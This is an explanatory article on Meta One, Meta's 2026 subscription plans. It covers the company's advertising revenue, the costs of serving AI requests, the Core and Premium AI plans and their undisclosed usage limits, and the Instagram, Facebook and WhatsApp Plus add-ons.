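# Meta One: Meta's Paid Subscriptions for Its AI Chatbot

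## How did Meta earn its money before it charged for AI?

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, sells subscriptions under the brand Meta One. Some plans give customers more use of Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Others add features to a single app, or offer tools and support to creators and businesses. Meta announced its first paid plans for the chatbot on 27 May 2026. Until then, anyone could use Meta AI for free, much like the apps, and Meta earned its money in other ways.

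### Advertising

Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertisers. Instagram shows adverts between posts, and Meta auctions each slot. Advertisers say what they will pay and what result they want, such as a click or a purchase. Meta's software estimates how likely the viewer is to respond to each advert, and uses both that estimate and the bid to choose which one to show.

On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said revenue depends on how engaging the apps are and how well Meta turns that engagement into money. Both were rising. In the first three months of 2026, Meta showed 19% more adverts than a year earlier, and the average price of an advert rose 12%. Together, these increases amount to growth of about 33% (1.19 × 1.12), which matches the rise in advertising revenue that Meta (2026) reported in its quarterly accounts.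 Those accounts divide the company's income as follows.

| Source of revenue | January to March 2026 | Share of total | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $55,024 million | 97.7% | +33% |
| Other revenue from the apps | $885 million | 1.6% | +74% |
| Reality Labs (smart glasses, headsets) | $402 million | 0.7% | −2% |
| Total | $56,311 million | 100% | +33% |

About 3.56 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps on an average day in March 2026. Dividing that quarter's advertising revenue by this number gives roughly $15.50 per person, or a little over $5 a month. The amount varies widely, because advertisers pay far more to reach shoppers in rich countries than in poor ones. Still, the average explains why Meta has always preferred a large audience to fees. Each additional Instagram user costs the company very little and brings in more advert views, while an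 entry charge would drive many people away. The audience grew to a daily average of 3.64 billion in the third quarter, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

AI was already earning Meta money before anyone paid for its chatbot. Meta uses it to choose which posts and adverts a person sees. Li told analysts in April 2026 that better ranking had raised the time people spent on Reels, Instagram's short videos, by 10% in the quarter. Changes to the advertising models had raised the conversion rate of one type of advert by more than 6%, so more viewers went on to do what the advertiser wanted. These are Meta's own measurements, and the company does not say how many dollars each improvement brought in. But these improvements are the reason Meta could spend heavily on AI for years without selling any to the public. The apps made an operating profit of $26.9 billion in the quarter,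 easily covering a $4.0 billion loss at Reality Labs.

### What people already paid for

The second line of the table, "Other revenue," is what Meta's apps earn from anything except advertising. Its larger items are subscriptions and WhatsApp paid messaging, where businesses pay to send messages to their customers. It does not include glasses and headsets.

News reports often use a bigger number. The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* puts Meta's non-advertising revenue at $1.29 billion for the quarter, about 2.3% of the total. This figure combines other revenue with revenue from Reality Labs. It is a fair measure of how much Meta depends on advertising, but far too high as an estimate of subscription income. Meta does not publish subscription income separately, so we know only that it was some part of the $885 million in other revenue.

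Most of Meta's subscription income before 2026 came from Meta Verified, which it introduced in 2023. For a monthly fee, Meta checks the subscriber's identity, puts a blue badge on the account, watches for impostors and gives access to customer support. The service appeals mainly to people with a reputation or a business to protect, and Meta later added versions for companies. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Li said paid messaging and Meta Verified had driven a 59% rise in other revenue, to $690 million.

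In January 2026 Meta announced that it would test a different kind of subscription, and that spring it ran tests on Instagram and WhatsApp. Ordinary users could pay a few dollars for extra features, while the apps themselves stayed free.

Other revenue has kept growing since. It first reached $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call, gives $1.1 billion for the third. Advertising grew so fast over the same months that other revenue still made up less than 2% of the total.

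### Meta AI and its billion users

Meta AI is a general-purpose chatbot like OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. It answers questions, drafts text, makes pictures, interprets photographs and helps with shopping. It differs from them in where people find it. It has its own app and website, but Meta has also put it into the search bars and chats of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and into its smart glasses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that people use it most on WhatsApp.

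This placement helps explain why the audience is so large, and why the number needs care. Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, double the figure for September 2024, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta AI now has 1B monthly active users*. In October 2025 the count was "more than a billion", and The Next Web still used a figure of roughly a billion when the paid plans appeared. In July 2026 Zuckerberg gave a growth rate instead of a total, saying that 60% more people were using the assistant each day than before Meta rebuilt it that spring. That percentage can't be applied to the billion, because it refers to daily users rather than monthly ones.

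It is also unclear how many of the billion users meant to use a chatbot. eNCA's *Meta AI bot used a billion times monthly* noted that Zuckerberg's figure did not separate people who sought out the assistant from those who encountered it passively through features of the apps. Engadget's *Meta AI already has 1 billion active users* said that it is very easy to activate the assistant by accident. Someone who taps the wrong icon in WhatsApp once a month may well be included in the count, but is unlikely to pay for a subscription.

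Meta replaced the model behind its chatbot only weeks before it began to charge. On 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark, a language model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research group it had set up the previous year. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Meta’s new model is Muse Spark* that this was Meta's first model since Llama 4, released almost exactly a year earlier. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes the model as small and fast by design. Muse Spark ran the Meta AI app and website from the day of its release and had spread through Meta's other apps by the middle of May. Users could choose the Instant setting for quick replies or the Thinking setting for harder questions.

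Muse Spark can interpret photographs as well as text, but the lab did not release its first image generator, presented in Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), until July. In May, then, Meta was relying on other models to make pictures and video, some of them from outside suppliers. Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-made videos, in September 2025 with help from two specialist companies, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, according to The Keyword's *Meta launches Vibes, an AI video feed to create short videos*. Cliprise, a company that sells access to image models, quotes a CNBC report from April 2026 that Vibes was still using Black Forest Labs' technology. It puts the value of that contract at $140 million over two years. Cliprise has an interest in promoting the models it sells, so the sum should be treated with some caution, but the arrangement fits what Meta had said in September.

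### Why an answer costs more than a post

A post on Facebook is cheap for Meta to serve. Someone else made it, usually for free, and Meta stores it and sends the same file to everyone who sees it. AI adds some cost, because since early 2026 Meta has run every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels through a language model to work out what it is about. But Meta can process each post once and spread that cost over the post's whole audience.

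Ranking posts and adverts requires new computation for each viewer, but Meta can use more computation when it is likely to earn more. One of its newer advertising systems sends requests to a more complex and expensive model only when a sale looks more likely.

Neither of these savings applies to an AI answer. The model writes each answer for one person and can reuse hardly any of the work for the next. It writes a fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment takes another pass through the network, so a thousand-word reply costs far more than a ten-word one. The cost also doesn't depend on whether the subject interests advertisers. A student who asks for twelve drafts of a history essay uses a lot of computing and may show no sign of wanting to buy anything.

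Some requests multiply the work:

- **Extended reasoning.** In Thinking mode the model takes a few extra moments over a prompt, as Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026) puts it. During those moments it is generating intermediate text, which uses computing just as the visible answer does. Meta AI can also split a task among several copies of itself. In Meta's own example, a family planning a trip to Florida gets one agent to draft the itinerary, another to compare Orlando with the Keys and a third to look for things the children would like, all at the same time.
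- **Images.** A typical image generator starts with random noise and refines the whole picture over many passes. Muse Image goes further. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that its pictures get better as it uses more hardware, and that it reviews its own output and makes changes before the user sees anything.
- **Video.** A clip of a few seconds contains a hundred frames or more, and they have to agree with one another.

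Meta doesn't disclose how much more each of these costs in cents. It reports a single figure for the cost of revenue, $10.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which covers everything from chatbot replies to storing holiday photographs. The ranking above is based on how the models work and on what Meta chose to limit. Costs can also fall quickly. According to AlphaSense, Meta expects to make the computing behind Muse, the personal agent it launched in late summer 2026, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, partly by using smaller models and idle capacity at quiet hours.

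All this computing runs on machines that Meta has to buy or rent in advance. Capital expenditure is the money a company spends on things it will use for years, which for Meta are mostly servers, data centres and the networks between them. Meta spent $19.8 billion this way in the first quarter of 2026, out of a planned $125 billion to $145 billion for the year. Very little of this spending reduces profit straight away. If a server lasts five years, Meta deducts its price from profit gradually over those years, as depreciation. Meta's depreciation and amortization for the quarter was $6.0 billion, less than a third of its capital expenditure.

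A company can therefore report a healthy profit while its cash is running down, so investors watch free cash flow, which is the cash from operations minus capital expenditure. In the first quarter, Meta's operations brought in $32.2 billion in cash and its capital expenditure was $19.8 billion, which left $12.4 billion in free cash flow. In the second quarter, capital expenditure rose to $31.1 billion and free cash flow fell to $784 million, although Meta reported a profit of $15.8 billion.

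### The case for charging

Zuckerberg had talked about making money from the chatbot long before the plans appeared. At the May 2025 shareholder meeting, his plan was to improve the assistant first and build a business around it later. BusinessGhana reports that he mentioned two options, paid recommendations, which would be a form of advertising, or a subscription "so that people can pay to use more compute". When asked on a call in April 2026 how Meta would earn a return on its AI spending, he described the company's usual approach of getting a product to billions of people before focusing on revenue. Later in the call, he predicted that people who wanted more from AI agents would pay a lot for "premium or high compute versions".

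The plans that followed four weeks later work on that principle. They sell a larger usage allowance, which is the amount of image generation, video generation and other costly AI use a plan permits in a given period. Casual conversation with Meta AI stays free, and The Next Web reports that the caps on free users apply to images, video and extended reasoning. Heavy Instagram use brings in more advertising money because people who scroll more see more adverts, but heavy use of a free chatbot mostly adds to Meta's computing bill. An allowance lets Meta limit that bill or charge for it.

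## What did Meta announce in May 2026, and what became of the plans?

On 27 May 2026, Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, introduced the Meta One name in an Instagram video, along with three groups of subscriptions: app plans for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp; AI plans for Meta AI; and professional plans for creators and businesses.

The app plans were the least surprising part of the announcement after the spring's tests. The Miami Herald notes that screenshots of Instagram Plus had circulated since late March.

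### One launch and two tests

The three groups were at different stages when Gleit spoke. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta launches paid tiers for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp*, and iAfrica reported these prices, places and dates:

| Group | Plans and monthly prices | Stage on 27 May | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| App plans | Instagram Plus $3.99, Facebook Plus $3.99, WhatsApp Plus $2.99 | Launch under way | Worldwide |
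| AI plans | Meta One Plus $7.99, Meta One Premium $19.99 | Test due to start in June | Singapore, Guatemala, Bolivia |
| Professional plans | Meta One Essential $14.99, Meta One Advanced $49.99 | Test due to start later that week | Markets including Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh |

News reports often blurred these differences. The Keyword's *Meta launches paid plans across its apps* described the app plans as "live globally" on 27 May, but Gleit said only that Meta was "starting to roll out" the three plans. Fox Business' *Meta rolls out paid subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* reported that Meta expected the worldwide rollout to begin in the coming weeks, so someone who looked for Instagram Plus on the evening of 27 May may well not have found it.

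Accounts of the AI plans differ more. The Star's *Meta to sell AI chatbot subscriptions to offset spending* (2026), a story from the news agency Bloomberg, says the subscription "is rolling out" in the three countries, and The Next Web used similar words. But Tolomia wrote that Meta would begin testing the plans the following month. Katanich (2026), in *Meta launches subscription push to ease investor concerns over soaring AI costs*, gave the same timing, citing the broadcaster CNBC. Gleit's statements support the later timing. In the video, Gleit spoke of "testing new subscription plans", and iAfrica reports that Gleit acknowledged the AI and professional plans were still experimental. So probably nobody could buy the paid version of the chatbot yet on the day the plans made headlines.

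### What the plans were for

Gleit presented the subscriptions as extras for enthusiasts. She said the app plans had features "that our community already loves", and the plans still in testing were for people who wanted "to unlock more from our apps and AI glasses". Social Media Today quotes her as saying that the AI plans in particular would give subscribers more capacity for "bigger more complex requests". A Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg that the $7.99 plan was for people who often make images and videos with Meta AI or rely on its extended reasoning, and that the $19.99 plan offered more of both.

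Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions, told Bloomberg that Meta planned to expand the app plans globally and let people buy them as a bundle. She said it hoped to later sell access to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user, alongside the subscriptions. Gleit also wanted to simplify the range, saying, "Eventually, we see Meta One as the one place" for subscriptions across the apps. But Meta kept selling Meta Verified separately for the time being.

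In the remarks the press quoted, neither executive said the plans were meant to pay for Meta's data centres. That explanation came mostly from outside the company. Bloomberg called the AI plans a key step towards a business that could help offset Meta's AI investments. Nusca (2026), in *With subscription plans, Meta finally moves to diversify its revenue*, imagined Zuckerberg looking for new revenue to show impatient investors, but called this only the "apparent" thinking. Ben Barringer, head of technology research at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, told Katanich that the subscriptions were "unlikely to be a major driver" at first. He thought it was more significant that Meta had included AI models in the offer, which suggested that the company wanted to earn something back on its capital expenditure.

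Both explanations are plausible, given Zuckerberg's talk of premium versions on the April call. A few million customers would make the plans a success if they are extras for enthusiasts, but Meta would need far more if the plans are meant to pay for data centres.

### Why Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia?

Meta doesn't appear to have given a reason for its choice of countries. Bloomberg's story, which draws on the interview with Ma, names the three countries and says only that more would follow. The closest thing to an explanation is in Digital Watch's *Meta turns to subscriptions amid growing AI infrastructure costs*, which says some Meta One tests would start in selected markets outside the European Union. All seven countries in the table are outside the EU, but so are most countries, so this does little to explain why Meta chose them.

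Outsiders can only infer the rest, but Meta likely chose these countries partly for their small populations. Singapore has about 6 million people, Bolivia about 12 million and Guatemala about 18 million, which is tiny compared with Meta's worldwide audience. If the price was wrong, or subscribers used far more computing than Meta expected, the mistake would cost Meta little and few people would notice.

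Meta may also have chosen the three countries because their incomes differ. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, while $7.99 is a far larger part of a monthly wage in Guatemala and Bolivia. Meta could therefore learn how demand for the same product varies with income before it set prices for bigger markets. It could also compare English speakers with Spanish speakers. The choice was sensible if these were the reasons, but Meta has published no results from the three countries.

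### A charge for the glasses

By late June Meta One was reaching some customers. David Woodland, a Meta employee, wrote on X that the company was "gradually rolling out Meta One", Hutchinson (2026) reported on 1 July in *Meta will charge for access to advanced AI features*. Woodland added that Meta One Premium would give owners of Meta's smart glasses premium support for the device and more use of conversation focus, which amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is talking to in a noisy place. Meta confirmed the change on 30 June.

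Until then, every software feature built into the glasses had been free, according to UploadVR's *Subscription Now Required For Longer Access To Some Meta Glasses Features*. Owners could still use conversation focus without paying, but only for a limited time, and Premium gave them more hours. In May, Gleit had promised new benefits for glasses users within weeks. The first benefit, these extra hours, came with a new limit on a feature that existing owners had been using for free.

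Meta had introduced Premium as a plan for heavy users of its chatbot. With this change, a month later, it also used the plan to charge for a device feature.

### Meta One Plus becomes Meta One Core

Meta renamed the cheaper AI plan from Meta One Plus to Meta One Core sometime between 27 May and 26 July. The new name appears in a search engine's copy of Meta's help page from 26 July. Meta seems to have made no announcement about the change.

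The trade press noticed a month later, on 26 August, when Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds new AI subscription packages*, described screenshots posted by app researcher Radu Oncescu. They showed two plans, Meta AI Core and Meta AI Premium. Hutchinson took Core to be a new product, a middle option for people who wanted more than the free service but didn't need Premium.

More likely, Meta renamed Meta One Plus to Core. Meta One Plus had filled that gap since May. Core launched in September at the same $7.99 price and also included the app plans, and Meta One Plus has disappeared from Meta's list. Hutchinson also describes Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus as verification packages, apparently confusing them with Meta Verified, so the article's account of the range isn't very reliable.

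Meta hasn't explained the new name, but the old one was confusing. A customer could buy Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus, WhatsApp Plus or Meta One Plus, which included the other three.

### The September launch

On 15 September Meta presented the whole range again, this time as a full launch. It now advertised more than 50 features, according to Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026), and said the service had reached 15 million subscriptions and trials during its phased rollout. Monthly prices started at $2.99 for a single app, $7.99 for a personal bundle and $14.99 for a creator or business bundle. Telecompaper's *Meta updates social media subscription offers with new One, professional plans* lists the two personal bundles as Core at $7.99 and Premium at $19.99. None of these prices had changed since May. The apps' main functions and basic use of Meta AI stayed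 free.

Meta changed how it presented the cheaper AI plan. In May, reporters described it as a chatbot subscription that also came with the app plans. In September, Qureshi (2026), in *'Meta One' Subscriptions Launched for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp*, described Core as a bundle of the three app plans with additional AI use. It seems to be the bundle that Ma mentioned in May.

The three app plans cost $10.97 a month when bought separately, which is $2.98 more than Core. Someone who wants custom fonts on Instagram, extra pinned chats on WhatsApp and better statistics on Facebook therefore has good reason to buy Core, even if they never use Meta AI. From September on, a Core subscription was no longer good evidence that the customer wanted to pay for AI. A Premium subscription is better evidence, because the extra $12 a month pays mainly for more AI.

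Meta also said it would keep adding "agent skills" to help small businesses and creators with marketing, daily operations and content. This was a first step towards the AI agents that Ma had hoped to sell. Meta One would also expand "soon" to the company's AI glasses and to Edits, its video-editing app.

By late November Meta had carried out at least part of the plan for Edits. It had four professional plans by then, and its help page lists cloud storage for Edits projects among their benefits, from 3 terabytes with Meta One Essential to 30 terabytes with Meta One Max, the top plan. The entries for Core and Premium don't mention Edits.

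There is less sign of progress on the glasses. Meta's help page for Meta One Premium, in a copy from 24 November, lists Meta AI, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp as places where subscribers can use the plan's AI features, but doesn't mention the glasses. The list gives only examples, so the omission proves little. The charge for longer use of conversation focus began before the September launch.

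### Where can people buy the AI plans?

The September announcement covered only the markets where Meta sells the plans, though it sounded like a worldwide launch. Qureshi wrote that the plans were rolling out "globally across all supported markets", but a customer in Kenya or Portugal can't tell from that phrase whether they can subscribe. Diaz (2026), in *This is everything the Meta One subscriptions will offer*, also described a rollout in progress.

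Meta's own help pages are not much clearer. In a 25 November copy of its general page on Meta One, the company says at the top that the service "is currently in limited testing and isn’t available everywhere yet", but further down that it "is becoming available globally" through Meta's iPhone and Android apps. The Premium page includes both statements. Meta's page about Core still had the testing notice on 4 December, eleven weeks after the launch.

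The two statements can both be true if Meta is adding countries or accounts in stages, but the notice may also be left over from the summer. Meta clearly doesn't update these pages together. On the general page, it says it is still working on web sign-up, while on a copy of the Premium page from one day earlier, it says the plan is already becoming available on the web. The notice is therefore weak evidence that sales are still restricted to a small test.

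None of the three pages lists countries. As of early December 2026, then, the AI plans are on sale much more widely than in a closed trial but not everywhere, and the exact list isn't public. Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia are the only countries Meta has named for them. The prices in US dollars don't prove that Americans can subscribe, since Meta also quoted dollars in May for a test in three other countries. It is also unclear whether the plans have reached the European Union, where Meta chose not to begin its tests.

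People have to check the app to see whether they can subscribe. If the option is missing, Meta says the plan may not be available to them yet. Core subscribers must be at least 18 or have reached the local age of majority, and they need a personal account in good standing. Facebook Pages and professional Instagram accounts don't qualify for Core or Premium. Apple's or Google's app store handles the payment. The benefits can differ with the subscriber's location and the apps they use, so Meta shows each customer what is included before they pay.

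## What does an AI subscriber get, and how do the limits work?

Both AI plans offer more of what Meta AI already does for free. iAfrica reported in May that the two plans had the same features, but that Premium allowed more of the requests that need a lot of computing. Someone who pays $19.99 a month can make more pictures than a free user. Meta's help pages don't promise subscribers a smarter chatbot, and nothing in Meta's descriptions suggests that they get better answers to ordinary questions.

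### The free service and the two plans

| | Free | Core, $7.99 a month | Premium, $19.99 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat with Meta AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making and editing images | Up to a daily limit | "More" | "Expanded" |
| Making and editing videos | Up to a daily limit | "More" | "Expanded" |
| Thinking mode | Up to a limit | More in July, no longer listed by November | More in July, no longer listed by November |
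| Conversation focus on smart glasses | 3 hours a month | No extra hours listed | 15 hours a month |
| Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus | No | Yes | Yes |
| When the image and video allowance refreshes | Daily | Monthly | Monthly |

The words in quotation marks are Meta's own, and it gives no numbers to go with them.

The apps where subscribers can use their extra allowance vary by feature. Meta's help page about AI usage, updated in early July, lists Meta AI, Facebook, Messenger and Instagram for paid image and video generation. The later page about Premium adds WhatsApp. Thinking mode works only in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, not in WhatsApp, where Zuckerberg says people use the assistant most.

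Meta's pages are inconsistent about whether subscriber benefits work on computers. In July, Meta told subscribers with missing benefits to check that they were on a phone, because the benefits didn't work on computers or in a mobile browser. But that same month it advertised Thinking mode on meta.ai as a benefit. The rest of the troubleshooting advice is mostly about the Facebook and Instagram apps, so Meta probably wrote it with the app plans in mind. By December, Meta was describing Core as available on the web and on phones.

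### How Meta counts usage

Free users have a daily limit. When they reach it, they can subscribe or wait for the limit to refresh.

Subscribers get a monthly allowance instead. It refreshes at the start of each billing cycle, which depends on the date the person joined. In an example from Meta, someone who subscribes on 15 January pays again on 15 February and 15 March. Someone who joins on the 31st pays on the last day of any shorter month.

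All of a subscriber's profiles share one allowance if they are linked in Accounts Center, Meta's settings page for managing several profiles together. Making a video on Instagram therefore leaves less of the allowance to use on Messenger.

Any allowance left at the end of the monthly cycle expires. Meta forbids subscribers to sell the allowance, give it away or move it to another account, and says it has no cash value. These rules date from July, but in December Meta still described the Core allowance as monthly.

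A monthly allowance suits people who need a lot at once. Someone designing invitations may want forty pictures in one evening and none for the rest of the month, and a daily limit could stretch that job over a week. The monthly allowance also limits Meta's costs, because each subscriber can use only so much computing in a month and can't carry unused allowance into the next. But a subscriber who runs out early may have a long wait.

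### Running out after ten days

Suppose someone subscribes to Core on 15 January and uses up the allowance by 25 January. The allowance renews on 15 February, three weeks later. Ordinary chat still works in the meantime, because Meta doesn't charge for it. But a free user who reaches the image limit on 25 January can try again the next day. Can the subscriber also make more images the next day?

Meta doesn't say whether subscribers who reach the paid limit can still use the free daily allowance. On its AI usage page, it tells them they can wait for the next billing cycle and mentions no other option. Read strictly, this means they can't make any images or videos until then, which leaves them worse off than someone who pays nothing. But Meta also describes the plans on that page as offering "more usage than free", which would fit a paid allowance that comes on top of the daily one. Subscribers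 may well keep the free allowance, but Meta hasn't promised this.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. If free users could make 5 images a day and Core subscribers 300 a month, a subscriber who made 30 a day would run out after ten days. They could then make another 105 images before 15 February if the free limit applied, and none if it didn't. A free user who reached the limit every day would make 155 images over the same 31 days, about half of the subscriber's 300.

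The subscriber has few other ways to get more. Meta's help pages don't list a top-up. Cancelling and rejoining wouldn't reset the allowance straight away, because a cancelled plan runs until the end of its cycle. Upgrading to Premium brings a larger allowance, but Meta doesn't say whether it starts immediately or whether images already made on Core count against it.

Premium might not be enough anyway. To keep up the same pace for 31 days, this person needs 3.1 times the Core allowance. Premium costs 2.5 times as much as Core, and if its allowance is also 2.5 times as large, it will run out after 25 days.

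### What can't a buyer find out in advance?

Meta doesn't publish its limits on images, videos or Thinking mode, either for free users or for subscribers. Its plans for creators also describe AI limits with adjectives, from "more" through "even more" and "expanded" to "maximum", although the same page gives exact figures for cloud storage, links in posts and chats with support staff.

Meta may not publish its limits because the cost of AI changes quickly, and it can adjust an unpublished limit without announcing a cut. But Google publishes daily image and video limits for its Gemini plans, with a warning that they may change frequently, so Meta could do the same.

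Without those numbers, a buyer can't work out what a picture costs on either plan, or whether Premium is better value than Core. It is also unclear whether images and videos share one allowance or have separate ones. If they share one, a single video could use as much of it as dozens of pictures, because video needs much more computing. A longer clip could also count for more than a short one. Someone who mostly makes videos could therefore get far less out of Core than someone who makes only pictures, and can't tell before paying.

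Subscribers may find it hard to track how much usage they have left. In its instructions, Meta says the subscription screen in its apps shows the plan's status, next renewal date and payment method, but it doesn't mention a running total of what remains.

The best way to find out how far the allowance goes is a free trial, which Meta offers to some first-time subscribers but not in every region. A few days of normal use should give a rough idea if the trial includes the full allowance, but Meta doesn't say whether it does.

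The only published figure for the personal plans is for conversation focus, the hearing feature on Meta's smart glasses. Thurrott's *Meta Introduces Monthly Usage Limit for an Accessibility Feature* reported that owners get 3 hours a month for free and 15 hours with Premium. Unused hours don't carry over, according to Engadget's *Meta puts rate limits on its smart glasses' Conversation Focus feature*. The same rule applies to images and videos, but their free limit is daily rather than monthly.

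Owners can work out whether this offer suits them. For example, someone who wants help hearing at a two-hour dinner every week needs about nine hours a month. The free hours cover one and a half dinners, while Premium covers them all with time left over. Meta doesn't give comparable information to people who want to make pictures.

### Did Meta drop Thinking mode from the plans?

According to The Decoder, longer reasoning was one of the main paid features in May, along with images and video. Meta's July page on AI usage still listed two paid benefits, "Generate more images and videos" and "More advanced reasoning".

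After that, the sources no longer mention the second benefit. Hutchinson mentioned image and video capacity in August but not reasoning. EMARKETER's *Meta AI’s paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption* likewise described the higher monthly limits as applying to "image and video creation". J-CAST News' *メタ、新サブスク「Meta One」開始 Instagram・WhatsApp横断でAI機能を拡張* (2026), a Japanese summary of the September launch, also names only images and video, as do Meta's own pages about the plans from November and December.

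This could be a harmless omission. Meta lists image and video models after the words "such as", so they are only examples. Meta also doesn't seem to have announced that subscribers would lose anything.

But the layout of the November page suggests that somebody removed the benefit on purpose. The list under Premium's AI allowance has one entry, "Generate more images and videos". The July list had the same entry, followed by a second one that is now gone. It would also be strange for Meta to accidentally omit a major benefit from the descriptions of both plans and leave it out for months.

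Meta has probably stopped selling extra use of Thinking mode, but it is less certain what subscribers get. Meta may have raised or removed the limit for free users, which would leave little to charge for, or it may still give subscribers more without advertising it. Either way, the July page is a poor reason to buy a plan today. Anyone who wants a subscription mainly for harder questions should first check whether they ever reach the free limit.

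### Who can subscribe?

Both AI plans require a personal account. Meta states that subscribers must be adults on its page about Core but not on its page about Premium. The rule probably applies to Premium too, since Meta warns that its lists of conditions are incomplete.

The account rule applies to the app where the person subscribes. Someone who runs a shop through a professional Instagram account can't buy Core there, but could presumably buy it through a personal Facebook profile. Meta doesn't explain whether they could then use the allowance on the linked shop account. It sells separate plans to businesses and creators, so it has a reason to keep them separate from personal subscribers.

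Meta also says that its paid benefits are not meant for governments or political bodies, "including politicians", and that it may revoke their subscriptions.

### Paying and cancelling

The plan renews every month through Apple's or Google's app store until the subscriber cancels. If a payment fails, Meta charges any backup payment method. Without one, the subscriber may get what Meta calls "a short grace period" to fix the problem before the plan ends. A free trial automatically becomes a paid subscription. If someone cancels during the trial and then rejoins, the trial's original end date still applies.

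Meta ties each subscription to the app, type of device and account used to buy it. For example, Meta says someone who subscribed in Instagram on an Android phone needs Instagram, an Android device and the same Google account to change the subscription. This could be a nuisance for anyone who switches to an iPhone, though Meta also says people can cancel through Accounts Center in a computer's browser.

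To avoid another charge, subscribers have to cancel at least 24 hours before the billing period ends. They can cancel in the Facebook, Instagram or Meta AI app, or in the settings of the app store. Only the owner of the Apple or Google account that paid can cancel through the store. Meta warns that deleting the app or signing out doesn't cancel the subscription.

Meta doesn't refund the rest of the month when a subscriber cancels, unless the law requires it. The subscriber keeps the plan's benefits, including any unused AI allowance, until the billing cycle ends. Someone who wants the plan for only one month can therefore cancel soon after paying and still use it for the full month.

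## What do the Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp plans add, and does paying remove adverts?

Core and Premium both include Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus, which Meta also sells separately. They add small extras for posting stories, decorating a profile or organising chats. None of them removes adverts, although at least one report in May claimed that Meta One did.

| Plan | Monthly price | Main extras |
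|---|---|---|
| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | Story tools, hidden story viewing, more pinned posts, custom fonts and icons |
| Facebook Plus | $3.99 | Similar to Instagram Plus, including longer stories and viewer statistics |
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | More pinned chats, colour themes, ringtones, animated stickers |

These are US dollar prices, and Meta charges less in some countries. *Instagram Plus 2026*, a guide from Metricool, which sells social media tools, reports that Instagram Plus costs ¥319 in Japan, the same as during the spring test. That is roughly half the American price.

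### Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus

Seven of the 11 Instagram Plus features that Social Media Today listed at launch were for stories, the photos and short videos that normally disappear after 24 hours. Subscribers can keep a story up for an extra 24 hours and send friends large animated hearts. They can also create unlimited audience lists in addition to the existing Close Friends list, for example to share holiday pictures only with relatives.

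Subscribers can also use Story Spotlight once a week to put a story at the front of their followers' row of stories. Social Media Today pointed out that this can't work for everyone if many people pay. Suppose a user follows 350 accounts. If seven of them use Story Spotlight every week, the user gets an average of one such story a day, and it can go first. If 140 of them use it, the user gets an average of 20 a day, and only one can go first.

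Subscribers can also search a story's list of viewers for a particular name and see the total number of times people replayed the story, but not who replayed it. Fact Crescendo's *No, Instagram Does Not Let Users See Who Rewatched Their Stories* (2026) corrected a rumour that the replay feature identifies those people.

Free users can already work out much the same replay total by subtracting the number of viewers from the number of views, unless the paid count measures something else. Instagram's help page on stories explains that the ordinary view count includes replays, while the viewer list names each account. If a story has 140 views from 100 named accounts, people have replayed it 40 times.

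The remaining four features change the app's icon, the font of the user's bio and the way posts appear on a profile. Subscribers can pin up to six posts to the top of their profile, or add a post there without sending it to followers' feeds. A photographer could use this to upload thirty old pictures without flooding everyone's feed. Instagram has promised more features, and Metricool's guide already mentions message previews and special fonts for stories and chats, which weren't in the launch list.

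Facebook Plus is less well documented. 9to5Mac (2026) described its features as similar to those of Instagram Plus, and Tolomia mentioned viewer statistics, longer stories and animated reactions for both plans.

Social Media Today considered most of the Instagram features minor and thought Meta had little choice. If subscribers got a much better Instagram, free users might resent it and leave, and Meta needs them to see adverts. That seems right. Free users are unlikely to resent missing an extra font, but such a minor feature also gives people little reason to pay.

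### WhatsApp Plus

WhatsApp Plus is the cheapest plan and probably the most practical for people with many conversations. Subscribers can pin 20 chats to the top of the screen, while free users can pin three, according to iThinkDifferent's *WhatsApp Plus subscription adds themes, chat pinning, and more features*. They can also use lists to manage several chats at once, according to Cult of Mac.

The rest is mostly decoration. iThinkDifferent counted 18 colour themes and 14 app icons in an early version, so the numbers may have changed. Tolomia also lists exclusive ringtones and sticker packs. Some stickers play a full-screen animation that recipients see even without a subscription. Cult of Mac called this possibly Meta's smartest trick. Each time a subscriber sends one, a friend sees what the plan offers without Meta paying for an advert.

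### Watching a story in secret

People who post a story on Instagram can normally see a list of who watched it. Story Preview, an Instagram Plus feature, lets subscribers watch without appearing on that list. Instagram advertises it as a way to view stories "without the pressure to react", according to 9to5Mac.

According to Instagram's help page, subscribers who only preview a story are left out of both its viewer list and its view count, so the person who posted it can't tell they saw it. The same applies when someone shares an Instagram story to Facebook and a subscriber previews it there.

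Story Preview makes another paid feature, searching the viewer list, less reliable. If a subscriber searched for a former partner's account and found nothing, it used to mean that account hadn't watched the story. Now the former partner may have watched it with a subscription of their own. No Instagram plan reveals hidden viewers.

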